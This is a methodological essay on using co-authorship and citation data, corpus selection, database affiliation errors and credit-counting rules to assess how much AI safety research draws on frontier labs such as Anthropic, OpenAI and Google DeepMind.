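# Mapping AI Safety Research with Co-authorship and Citation Data: Does It Draw on the Frontier Labs?

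## The question and the records that can answer it

People inside and outside AI safety research, the work of preventing harm or misbehaviour by AI systems, disagree about how far it draws on the frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models. Bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publication records, can provide evidence on this question. Its basic methods date from the 1960s and 1970s and are much older than the field of AI safety. Most of the bibliometric evidence comes from the author names and affiliations on a paper's first page and the list of references at its end.

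### What the first and last pages record

A paper's first page lists its authors and the institution each one claims as an affiliation. People listed on the same paper are co-authors, which bibliometricians take as a sign that they worked together. This is fairly reliable, though on a paper with eighty authors, some may never have spoken to each other.

The last pages of a paper list the earlier works it cites. Each citation points from the newer paper to the older one, so if any knowledge passed between them, it went from the older paper to the newer. Authors cite work to build on it, compare results or criticize it, so a citation is better evidence that they knew of the work than that they drew on it.

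An analyst turns these records into networks of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). In a co-authorship network, each author is a node, and an edge joins every pair who share a paper. Replacing names with affiliations turns the same data into a network of institutions. For example, a paper by two people at Stanford and one at OpenAI becomes an edge between Stanford and OpenAI. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are arrows representing citations. Affiliations also let the analyst add up thousands of citations between papers into a few totals between institutions. This is convenient, but it treats everyone who lists the same institution as a single actor, which is often wrong.

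Citations can connect two papers in more than one way, as four invented papers show. Paper A, from a lab, describes a better way to train language models. Paper B, from a university, proposes a test for deception in AI systems. Paper C, from another university, runs B's test on a model trained with A's method, and cites A and B. Paper D, from a lab's safety team, fixes a flaw in the test and cites A, B and C.

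A direct citation links a paper to one it cites, as when C cites A. The example has five, two from C and three from D. Co-citation links two papers that later papers cite together. A and B do not cite each other, but C and D each cite both, so A and B have a co-citation count of 2. Bibliographic coupling links two papers that share references. C and D both cite A and B, so their coupling strength is also 2.

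Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019), in *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*, give the definitions in symbols. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if paper $i$ cites paper $j$, and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{coupling}(i,j)=\sum_k c_{ik}c_{jk} \qquad \text{co-citation}(i,j)=\sum_k c_{ki}c_{kj}$$

where $k$ runs over every paper in the database, including those outside the set under study (the corpus). Coupling settles for good once both papers are out. Co-citation can go on growing for decades, as new papers cite the old pair. Small (1973), in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature*, introduced the co-citation count with an example from particle physics, and found that its patterns differed significantly from those of coupling.

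Bibliometricians mostly use these measures to sort papers into topics, and they disagree about which works best. *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer* (2017) favours direct citation because the other two are indirect and so probably less accurate. Waltman and colleagues then tested the measures against the similarity of the papers' wording in cell biology, condensed matter physics and economics, and coupling performed better than direct citation. An earlier comparison by Klavans and Boyack, described in *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023), had found that direct citation performed better.

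This disagreement hardly matters for the question about the labs, since only direct citation has a direction. Even direct citation loses its direction if, like Waltman and colleagues, we count two papers as related when either cites the other. That works for sorting papers by topic, but it can't show whether safety researchers read the labs or the labs read safety researchers. Bibliographic coupling is still useful in one case. If lab and university safety papers share many references but seldom cite each other, the two groups are reading the same literature separately, and direct citation alone would make them look unrelated.

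### Where a paper comes from and what it is about

People who talk about "the labs" often confuse where researchers work with what they study. Separating the two gives four groups of papers: lab safety, lab capabilities, outside safety and outside capabilities. In the example, paper A is a lab paper about capabilities, meaning that its main aim is to make AI systems perform better. Paper D is a lab paper about safety, and B and C are safety papers from outside the labs. A university paper on a faster training algorithm would belong to the fourth group, outside capabilities.

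*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) nearly provides real counts for these boxes. Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers dated January 2020 to March 2025 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and used an OpenAI model to help sort them by subject.

| Origin | Safety and reliability | Other generative AI |
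|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 383 | 2,157 |
| Six universities | 795 | 6,104 |

Their table labels the larger counts "All Generative AI", but the four numbers add up to 9,439 only if those counts exclude the safety papers. If they do, safety makes up 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', close to the reported shares of 16% and 12%, which are adjusted for shared authorship.

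The fit with the four groups is rough. A paper that applies a language model to medical records would be counted in the right-hand column even though it isn't capabilities research, and six universities, with no nonprofits, represent only a small part of the world outside the labs. Even so, two thirds of the safety papers in this sample come from the universities.

Sorting by subject is harder than sorting by workplace. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's own research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (new ways to train models to behave well) and "alignment science" (checking whether they really do). The second category is hard to classify because it includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF also makes models more commercially valuable, and safety researchers have long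 argued about whether it "really" was safety research. Anthropic argues that it was, because later safety methods would have been impossible without it.

An analyst has to decide one way or the other, and the decision can shift many citations. Strauss and colleagues mention a single OpenAI paper on RLHF with about 13,000 citations, whereas all of Anthropic's papers in their data have 8,127 in total after the researchers split the credit for joint work.

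With the two axes apart, "safety draws on the labs" and "safety draws on capabilities research" become separate claims, and either can hold without the other. Here are three invented fields, with 100 references from safety papers in each:

| References to | Field X | Field Y | Field Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab safety | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Lab capabilities | 5 | 45 | 15 |
| Outside safety | 40 | 35 | 35 |
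| Outside capabilities | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| *All lab papers* | *50* | *50* | *20* |
| *All capabilities papers* | *15* | *60* | *60* |

X and Y look identical if only lab papers are counted, but researchers in X mostly read work by the labs' safety teams, while those in Y mostly read work by the people who make the models more capable. Counting only capabilities papers would make Y and Z look identical, even though most of the capabilities work read in Z comes from outside the labs. A study needs all four rows to support either claim.

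### The dispute over safety and capabilities

Much of the interest in these numbers comes from an argument over whether the labs should be building frontier models at all.

Some people argue that safety research needs those models, and so needs progress in capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 essay gives this as a major reason the company exists and makes four arguments for it. Some of the worst problems may arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects itself against written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge. Researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

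According to the essay, small models are not enough, though one could imagine a world in which they were. It also acknowledges that research done in the name of safety might speed up the release of dangerous systems.

Anthropic used a related argument in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would lead the field and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside commentary, dates the policy to 24 February 2026 and describes the main justification as a collective action problem.

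On the opposing view, "we need frontier models for safety" is an excuse for building them. Some critics reject the premise, arguing that safety researchers can make a lot of progress with theory and with experiments on small, old or openly available models, while each stronger model brings new hazards. Others could accept that frontier models teach us something and still think building them is too dangerous to be worth it.

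*The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, bluntly makes a related charge. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, who says he knows many researchers who consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

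Reference lists provide evidence on part of this question. If safety papers hardly ever cited capabilities papers, from the labs or elsewhere, it would be hard to argue that safety researchers depend on ideas from capabilities research. Heavy citation would support that claim, especially if the cited papers were recent. If safety papers in 2026 mostly cited capabilities papers from 2020, the progress since then would seem less necessary to safety research.

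But Anthropic's four arguments are about access to models, and a citation doesn't show whether a researcher used a model or only read about it. One researcher might run every experiment on a frontier model and cite its technical report, while another cites the same report only to mention recent progress and runs experiments on a five-year-old model. Their reference lists would look alike. It is also impossible to tell from citation counts whether a smaller model would have given the same result, whether a gain in safety was worth the added danger, or why a company's executives make an argument that could be both sound and convenient for them.

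The publication record also leaves out some of the labs' capabilities research. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish this research because it does not want to speed up progress. Citation counts will miss unpublished work, so they will understate what the labs' capabilities teams know and pass on by other routes. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's public papers between 2023 and 2024 and suggested competition as a possible cause. On the safety side, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that new work often comes out as preprints and blog posts. A study limited to journals and conferences would miss some of that work.

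### Three questions

What the records can answer comes down to three questions: who works with whom, whose work safety papers cite, and who cites safety papers.

Co-authorship shows who works with whom. *What holds AI safety together*, by social science PhD students at Columbia University, maps 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students decided against using citations because they could not find a convincing way to weight them by age in such a fast-moving field, and because they thought co-authorship, which people acknowledge publicly, was easier to interpret. Readers of the post still asked for a citation network, and for a matching map of capabilities research. The capabilities map matters more here, because a corpus of safety papers alone fills only two of the four boxes.

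*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) compares the two fields using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and finds that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. The same comparison could be made between safety and capabilities research.

Co-authorship doesn't show who drew on whom, though, and the link stays in the data after the collaboration ends. Geoffrey Irving, who signed the MisAnthropic Statement, proposed debate as a safety method in a 2018 paper with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who is now Anthropic's chief executive. A co-authorship network that covers 2018 still links Irving to Amodei.

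To learn whose work safety papers cite, an analyst needs only the corpus's reference lists and a label for each cited paper. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers a related question. It sorts AI papers by the industry funding their authors acknowledge, then examines what the papers cite and how old those references are. It reports that papers funded by Big Tech are more insular and more biased towards recent work. Funding is a third way to classify papers, separate from affiliation and subject. For example, a lab-funded university paper counts as an outside paper by affiliation.

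It is harder to establish who cites safety papers, since the citing papers can come from anywhere and the analyst needs a database far larger than the corpus. Citation totals are easy to find. In the data of Strauss and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. But a total doesn't distinguish between citations from a doctoral student in safety, a law professor and a rival lab's training team. The analyst has to sort the citing papers into groups before comparing the citations an institution receives with those it makes, and calling it a source of knowledge or a sink. The same sorting would show how often capabilities papers cite safety papers, which is how a method like RLHF ends up making models stronger, whatever its inventors intended.

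## Choosing the papers and finding their records

All three questions require a list of safety papers, and no official list exists. Some researchers have worked with 200 papers and others with 45,000. The lists differ in what their makers counted as safety and where they searched, and both choices affect how much of the frontier labs' work is included.

### Ways to choose the papers

The Columbia students picked their 200 papers by hand. They started from landmark papers and added others from X, from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (two websites where safety researchers post their work), and from Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers. They then checked the list against four expert reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus. A list made this way contains hardly anything off topic. But the students wanted the papers that practitioners regard as the canon, which favours well-known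 authors, who tend to have many co-authors. The 200 papers have 1,815 authors between them, so they average at least nine each.

One reader of the students' post noted that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers. The reader suspected that adding papers from similar programmes would bring the list to 400 or 500. The students agreed that a larger, less selective corpus would be an important check, though they had avoided selecting papers by keyword because they feared this would distort the picture of a fragmented field.

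Keywords let in a lot of irrelevant papers, so most people who use them add a second filter. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 conference papers and drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields. Some of the safety keywords are specific, such as "reward hacking", but others are general, such as "testing" and "validation". For the 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword, they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check from the title and abstract whether safety or ethics was the main topic. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 had matched only safety keywords. Among papers on language processing, the model removed almost two thirds of the keyword matches. This second filter could not recover safety papers that used none of the listed terms, because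 the model received only papers that had matched a keyword.

Strauss and colleagues also selected papers with keywords and then a model. Their keywords were so broad ("security", "evaluation", "trust") that about half of their 9,439 generative AI papers matched. The model cut these to 1,178.

Language models are now cheap enough to classify every paper without a keyword search. In 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. It sorted them into safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities, and put 2,328 (4.2%) under safety. This method doesn't exclude papers for lacking a particular keyword. It also labels capabilities papers in the same pass, which helps to fill all four groups from the previous section. The capabilities label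 is rough, though, because every paper has to go into one of the four classes, so "general capabilities" also includes theory and applications.

The dataset's weakness is that it covers only papers the three conferences accepted, leaving out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. It has 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but only 9 on AI control, the study of how to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers. It has 5 on "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them.

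Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took an earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added preprints from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 papers. This catches newer work, but it makes the chosen labs prominent in the collection before any citation analysis begins.

A search of a commercial database is skewed in the opposite direction. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety*, searched Scopus, Elsevier's database of journals, books and conference proceedings, for safety work from 1995 to June 2025. The papers they found have 3,971 citations in total. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 preprint that set out much of the field's technical agenda, alone has about 5,000 on Google Scholar. Google Scholar counts more kinds of document than Scopus, but the gap is still hard to explain unless the search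 missed much of what safety researchers read. The Scopus papers average 3.55 authors, well under half the figure for the students' canon, so the two lists probably describe rather different groups of people.

For *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a classifier on a deliberately very broad definition of safety and ran it over hundreds of millions of articles. The classifier found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, though ETO warns that some are false positives.

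| Corpus | How papers got in | Safety papers | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia students | Picked by hand | 200 | Famous papers and authors |
| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874 | Conference papers with established terms |
| Strauss and colleagues | Keywords, then a language model | 1,178 | Eleven chosen institutions |
| Three conferences | A language model reads every abstract | 2,328 | Peer-reviewed machine learning |
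| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Earlier collection plus websites | 1,780 | Known labs and researchers |
| ETO | Trained classifier | about 45,000 | Work loosely related to safety |

The definition of safety research can matter as much as the method. From 2019 to 2023, safety made up about 1% of the papers at the three conferences. ETO put it at about 2% of all AI research over nearly the same years. Strauss and colleagues, who include privacy, bias and security, put it at 12% of generative AI papers. An analyst who adopts the broadest definition will count much ordinary engineering as safety research, which will inflate the number of citations from safety research to ordinary engineering.

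### Why citation links make a poor filter

Another approach is to use citations to choose the papers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did this in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. It had already merged six sources, including Web of Science and Microsoft Academic Graph, and grouped the papers into clusters by their citation links. For the safety study, CSET looked for clusters about robustness (whether systems keep working in unusual conditions or under attack), interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what people want instead of writing the goal down). It used these clusters to examine how the areas had grown, which countries were active and which papers had been influential.

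Clusters are a reasonable tool for that, but a bad one for finding out whether safety researchers draw on outside work. A clustering program groups papers that cite each other, so the citation rate within a cluster will be high in any field.

In an invented example, 100 safety papers have 20 references each. Sixty come from a close-knit group, and each cites 12 papers from that group and 8 from outside safety. The other 40 come from people scattered across machine learning, and each cites 2 of the 100 safety papers and 18 papers from outside safety. If the analyst chooses papers by subject, the corpus includes all 100, and 800 of their 2,000 references (40%) are to other papers in the corpus. If the analyst chooses a citation cluster, the corpus will probably exclude the 40 papers from scattered researchers. In that case, 720 of the remaining 1,200 references (60%) are to papers in the corpus,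 and the field looks more insular although the citations are the same.

The forty lost papers also cite the most outside work, including capabilities research, so a clustered corpus will tend to understate how much safety research uses such work. The program may also add a capabilities paper to the cluster if safety papers cite it heavily enough, and citations to that paper will then count as safety research citing safety research.

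Adding papers by following the references of those already on the list has a milder form of the same problem, since it misses any paper that no listed paper cites. The Columbia students did a little of this when they used the references in a safety textbook. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly because they saw no way to find them all without following links between papers or authors, which would have distorted their study of those links. It is safer to choose papers by their content and look at who cites whom only afterwards.

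### How fast the field has grown

The dataset from the three conferences gives the clearest yearly figures, because the same model applied the same definition to every year.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
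| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Part of this growth comes from the conferences, which accepted more than four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. But safety's share also rose about 25-fold. Some of that increase may come from authors now calling work "safety" that they would once have called "robustness", but this probably doesn't explain most of it.

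Three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so an average over the whole corpus mostly describes those two years. To find out whether safety research has come to depend more on the labs, an analyst has to treat the periods separately. Estimates for the early years will be unreliable, since there are only nine papers from 2019. Recent papers have also had little time to collect citations, which distorts rankings of institutions.

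The field's membership has also changed. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026. The search for these links covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements. It probably missed about a tenth of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the difference. A corpus built from the websites of well-known safety organisations would have been a fair sample of the field in 2019 but would leave out most of the papers today.

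### What the databases get wrong

An analyst with a list of titles still needs each paper's authors, affiliations and references. Many researchers get this data from OpenAlex, a free database of over 500 million scholarly works, run by a nonprofit of the same name.

Affiliations are the hard part because authors type them however they like. Papers refer to the University of British Columbia in almost 200,000 different ways, according to OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem*. According to OpenAlex's documentation page *Institutions*, a machine-learning model matches the text of each affiliation to an entry in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list of research organisations. A set of rules, applied monthly, then fixes common mistakes, and ROR's own matching program fills some of the remaining gaps. On one benchmark, the process finds about 92%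 of the institutions it should, and about 93% of its matches are right.

OpenAlex matches papers to universities more accurately than to companies, so anyone comparing labs with universities has better data on the universities. For most universities, OpenAlex estimates that over 98% of matches are correct. Matches for companies are less accurate because companies often have few papers to train the model on and short names that are also ordinary words. For instance, the database linked a company called Optical Sciences to papers from the Optical Sciences Center at the University of Arizona. OpenAlex can't correctly match a company with no ROR entry, and may assign its papers to the organisation with the most similar name. The model also dates from April 2023, so only the rules and the second matching program can match organisations that joined ROR later.

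Anthropic has the worst known coverage. When Strauss and colleagues gathered their data in 2025, OpenAlex had no papers from the company, which was then four years old. ETO's *Anthropic*, which uses Web of Science among other databases, does little better. It lists 9 AI research articles up to 2024 and about 11 AI workers, and ranks the company 262nd by articles among those ETO follows. Strauss and colleagues counted 62 papers up to March 2025, after splitting the credit for joint work and including research posts from Anthropic's website.

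A single missing record can matter almost as much as a missing company. Strauss and colleagues' data seems to lack OpenAI's paper on RLHF, usually known as InstructGPT, which has about 13,000 citations. The data includes an earlier version under a different title, but lists no citations for it. All the authors were at OpenAI, so the paper would have raised the company's total of 17,709 citations by almost three quarters.

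OpenAlex has changed a lot since then, at first for the worse. In November 2025 it released a rebuilt version called Walden. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, compared the same 13 million journal articles in Walden and in a copy from two months earlier. In the older copy, 95% of articles from 2023 and 61% of those from 2025 had an institution attached. In Walden the figures were 84% and 54%. Coverage of Elsevier's 2025 articles fell to 6.3%. Jahn thinks that some publishers had stopped supplying affiliations and that technical faults at OpenAlex made the problem worse. Most safety papers are not journal articles, so the exact percentages may not apply to them.

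According to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), the team added 23.9 million missing affiliation texts in early 2026, which restored the institutions on about 20 million works. The team still had to fix missing abstracts and problems with records from arXiv, the main preprint archive in computer science. None of these announcements mentions Anthropic. Anyone repeating the work of Strauss and colleagues should first look up Anthropic's record, then check a few of its best-known papers to compare the original affiliation text with the institution OpenAlex matched it to.

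More than 60% of records across the whole database lack some or all institutional information, according to a 2024 finding cited in the review *OpenAlex* (2025). The review also shows a record in which the program mixed an author's real affiliation with institutions from the funding section and an unrelated South Korean pharmaceutical company. This kind of error is a nuisance for this subject because a lab that only paid for a paper, or supplied free access to a model, could be listed as an author's employer.

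Fattori (2026), in *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*, reported that a search by institution covers only each paper's first 100 authors. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models has more than 500. If an institution's people all appear after the first 100, a search for that institution would miss the paper, though the paper's own record still lists everyone.

An analyst can fill many of these gaps from the papers themselves. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 AI papers from arXiv and looked each one up in OpenAlex. For papers that weren't there, a program took the names, affiliations and email addresses from the web version. A language model then sorted the institutions into academic and industrial. On 100 records checked by hand, three models got between 86% and 91% right. In one of the paper's examples, the model mistakenly lists "Computer Science Engineering" as an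 academic institution. Email addresses helped where the affiliation text was unclear.

### Work that never reaches a database

Better matching can't recover papers that have no OpenAlex record. OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers but leaves out papers that companies publish only on their own websites. The data therefore omit both the citations to these papers and the citations they make to other work.

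Suppose a university safety paper cites 40 works, 10 of them from labs, and 4 of those 10 are available only on lab websites. If the database omits those 4, the analyst counts 6 lab works out of 36, or 17%, instead of 25%. The error makes safety research look more independent of the labs than it is, and it grows as the labs publish more of their work only on their own sites.

Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites for this reason. They left out product announcements, blog posts that repeated a paper, and system cards, which are long reports that labs publish with a new model to describe its capabilities and safety testing. System cards are hard to classify because they cover both safety and capabilities. But a researcher who tests a new model may cite its system card and nothing else from the lab, so leaving out the cards hides the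 kind of dependence that Anthropic says safety research has.

Collecting from websites can also produce inconsistent and incomplete records. One count of the labs' own publication pages, running to 2025, found 59 items from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind. These numbers are not comparable, because the OpenAI and Anthropic items were blog posts, while DeepMind's were papers from an index that starts only in 2023. The count also missed many Anthropic posts because the company keeps a second site for alignment research. The missing posts included the findings of a pilot exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models.

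Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are missed in a similar way. They mostly link to earlier work in the text instead of listing references, so a citation database has little to process. Ideas that first appeared there could be included in the students' canon but not in the Scopus and conference corpora.

Even arXiv has become less complete since October 2025, when it began restricting computer science review articles and position papers that have not been peer reviewed. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates that the rule could shut out nearly half of the papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category, compared with 3% in computer vision, and that it would affect papers on safety more than those on engineering topics. A fall in AI governance preprints after that date could therefore be due to arXiv's rules rather than a change in what people are writing.

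### Are the labs publishing less?

The main numerical evidence for this comes from Strauss and colleagues, who found that the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the fall reflects both competition and DeepMind's move from pure research towards building Google's Gemini products.

In the same data, output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Over the same two years, the number of AI papers on arXiv rose from 21,847 to 33,061, according to Maganur and Kejriwal, and the three conferences accepted a third more papers. Three large computer science universities are unlikely to have written fewer papers on generative AI at the height of the boom, so missing affiliations are a more likely explanation, at least for the universities. Jahn found that OpenAlex's coverage began to drop with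 journal articles published in 2024, even before Walden. DeepMind's output fell more than the others', so some of its fall may well be real, but this data can't show how much.

The evidence that labs keep capabilities research secret is stronger, though it comes more from what people in the field say than from counts. Safety researchers generally assume that none of the leading labs publishes most of its work on making language models more capable, while much of the safety work is still published. There are also second-hand reports from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that permission to publish has become harder to get. The count from the labs' websites, which stops in 2025, can't settle the question because it leaves out work that teams keep private.

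If the labs are withholding more of their research, the citation record will change in two ways. The labs' capabilities papers will dwindle faster than their safety papers, so safety researchers will seem to draw mainly on the labs' safety teams. The share of references to recent lab work will also fall, which would look like growing independence from the labs even if safety researchers were using the labs' models more than before.

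### Checking the corpus

The basic way to check the filter is to have a person label a sample of papers and compare the labels with the filter's decisions. The comparison gives estimates of the share of safety papers that the filter keeps and the share of other papers that it wrongly lets in. Because safety papers are rare, wrongly letting in even a small share of the others can put many off-topic papers in the corpus. If 400 of 10,000 papers are about safety, a filter that keeps 90% of them and 5% of the rest returns 360 safety papers and 480 others, so more than half of the corpus is off topic.

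Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 labelled papers. The safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 41% of the unrelated ones. The 91% is probably too high, since the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. The 41% is hard to reconcile with the full run, where only 13% of NeurIPS papers matched any keyword. The unrelated papers in the test also came from NeurIPS. A better test would draw papers at random from the whole collection, including those the filter had rejected, and label them before looking at the filter's decisions.

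When two people label the same papers, they will agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of papers on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two annotators on 120 papers. But the annotators agreed on 111 papers, and 111/120 is 0.925, so the figure seems to be the raw agreement rate, not corrected for chance. If each annotator accepted about half the papers, chance agreement $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.85, which is still very good.

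Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had more trouble getting a language model's scores to match their own. The model scored how far each paper engages with the other field, safety or ethics, and how far it combines the two. When they scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model (kappa) was only 0.48 on the first question and 0.38 on the second. They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed, changed their own scores if they found the explanations convincing, and reached 0.68 and 0.62. This may have corrected real mistakes, but it also meant their scores were no longer independent of the model's. The lower pair is therefore the fairer measure of independent agreement. The sample also contained many unusual papers, so agreement on ordinary ones could be higher.

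None of these scores would reveal that InstructGPT was missing. To catch such gaps, the analyst can list about thirty of the field's best-known papers before collecting anything, then check that each is in the data with the right institutions and a believable citation count. The same check shows whether the collection covers all of a lab's websites. A dated copy of everything downloaded is also worth keeping, because databases change from month to month.

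The last check is to repeat the analysis on a second corpus with a different bias. The students' canon and the three-conference dataset would make a good pair, since the canon favours famous work wherever it appeared and the dataset includes whatever the reviewers accepted. If safety papers cite the labs at about the same rate in both, the choice of papers probably doesn't explain the result. If papers in the canon cite the labs twice as often, the answer depends on whether "AI safety research" means the work insiders admire or the much larger number of papers that now carry the label.

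## Crediting papers to labs and universities

Many safety papers have authors at both labs and universities, so the analyst has to decide how to divide the credit for each paper. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018* (Gauffriau, 2020) lists 32 ways to do this. Many studies never explain which one they chose. Gauffriau also cites her earlier check of 99 bibliometric studies, in which the choice of method could have affected the results of two thirds.

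### What each rule measures

Full counting gives one whole credit to every institution named on a paper, however few of its people worked on it. It measures how many papers an institution had any part in. Databases usually return this kind of count, since a search for Stanford finds every paper with at least one Stanford author.

Fractional counting divides a single credit among the authors, who pass their shares on to their institutions. It measures contribution, or how much of the research an institution's people wrote. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, split an author's share equally if the author lists two institutions. If a paper has $n$ authors, and author $a$ lists $k_a$ institutions, then institution $i$ gets

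$$w_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a\text{ lists }i}\frac{1}{k_a}$$

A cruder version gives every institution on the paper an equal share. Waltman and van Eck argue against it using the example of a paper with nine authors at one organisation and one at another. Splitting the credit equally is probably a worse guess at who did the work than giving the first organisation 0.9 and the second 0.1.

Lead-institution counting gives all the credit for a paper to the institution that ran the project, usually taken to be the first author's. Using the first author works badly in fields that list authors alphabetically. Some analysts use the last or corresponding author instead, which can shift the credit from a university to a lab when a doctoral student is listed first and a supervisor from a lab last.

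Some analysts allow each author only one affiliation. This rule only determines which institution gets an author's share when the author lists two, so it has to be combined with one of the other counting rules, usually fractional counting.

### One paper under every rule

Suppose ten people write a paper. Six of them, including the first author, are at a university, three are at a lab, and one lists both affiliations.

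| Rule | University | Lab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Fractional, equal share per institution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lead author's institution only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One affiliation per author, tenth author assigned to the university | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| One affiliation per author, tenth author assigned to the lab | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

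The university's 0.65 is six full shares plus one half share, divided by ten. The lab's credit for this paper can be anywhere from zero to one full paper, depending on the rule.

*Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (Egghe and Rousseau, 2025) studies a compromise between full and fractional counting that raises an institution's fractional share to the power $1/k$. With $k=1$ the method is ordinary fractional counting, and as $k$ grows it approaches full counting. With $k=2$, the university would get $\sqrt{0.65}=0.81$ and the lab $\sqrt{0.35}=0.59$.

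The compromise gives institutions more credit for working with outsiders. If a lab has three authors on one five-author paper, it gets $\sqrt{3/5}=0.77$. If it has one author on each of three five-author papers, it gets $3\sqrt{1/5}=1.34$, although ordinary fractional counting would give it 0.6 in both cases. The method is poorly suited to this subject because the analyst wants to measure the labs' output separately from their collaboration.

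The usual objection to fractional counting is that authors don't contribute equally. Waltman and van Eck reply that the errors probably cancel out over a large set of papers, because an institution will get too much credit for some papers and too little for others. I expect this to hold when comparing two similar universities, but it is less safe to assume when comparing labs with universities.

A lab researcher who mentors a fellowship project may supply the idea and the access to a model but be only one of eight authors. If this happens often, fractional counting will consistently give the labs too little credit. If labs tend to list whole teams, it will give them too much. For example, a lab with 30 authors on a paper gets 91% of the credit when a university has three.

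### What the rules do to real rankings

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes two ways of counting the dataset's 2,328 conference papers by institution, and they produce very different rankings. Crediting each paper only to its leading institution puts MATS first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The labs lead when a paper counts for every institution affiliated with it, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

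Google DeepMind led only about 39% of the papers its people worked on. The post attributes the gap between the two rankings to lab researchers who co-author and mentor work led from outside the labs. Those papers are among the most relevant to whether safety research draws on the labs, but the ranking by leading institution leaves them out of the labs' totals.

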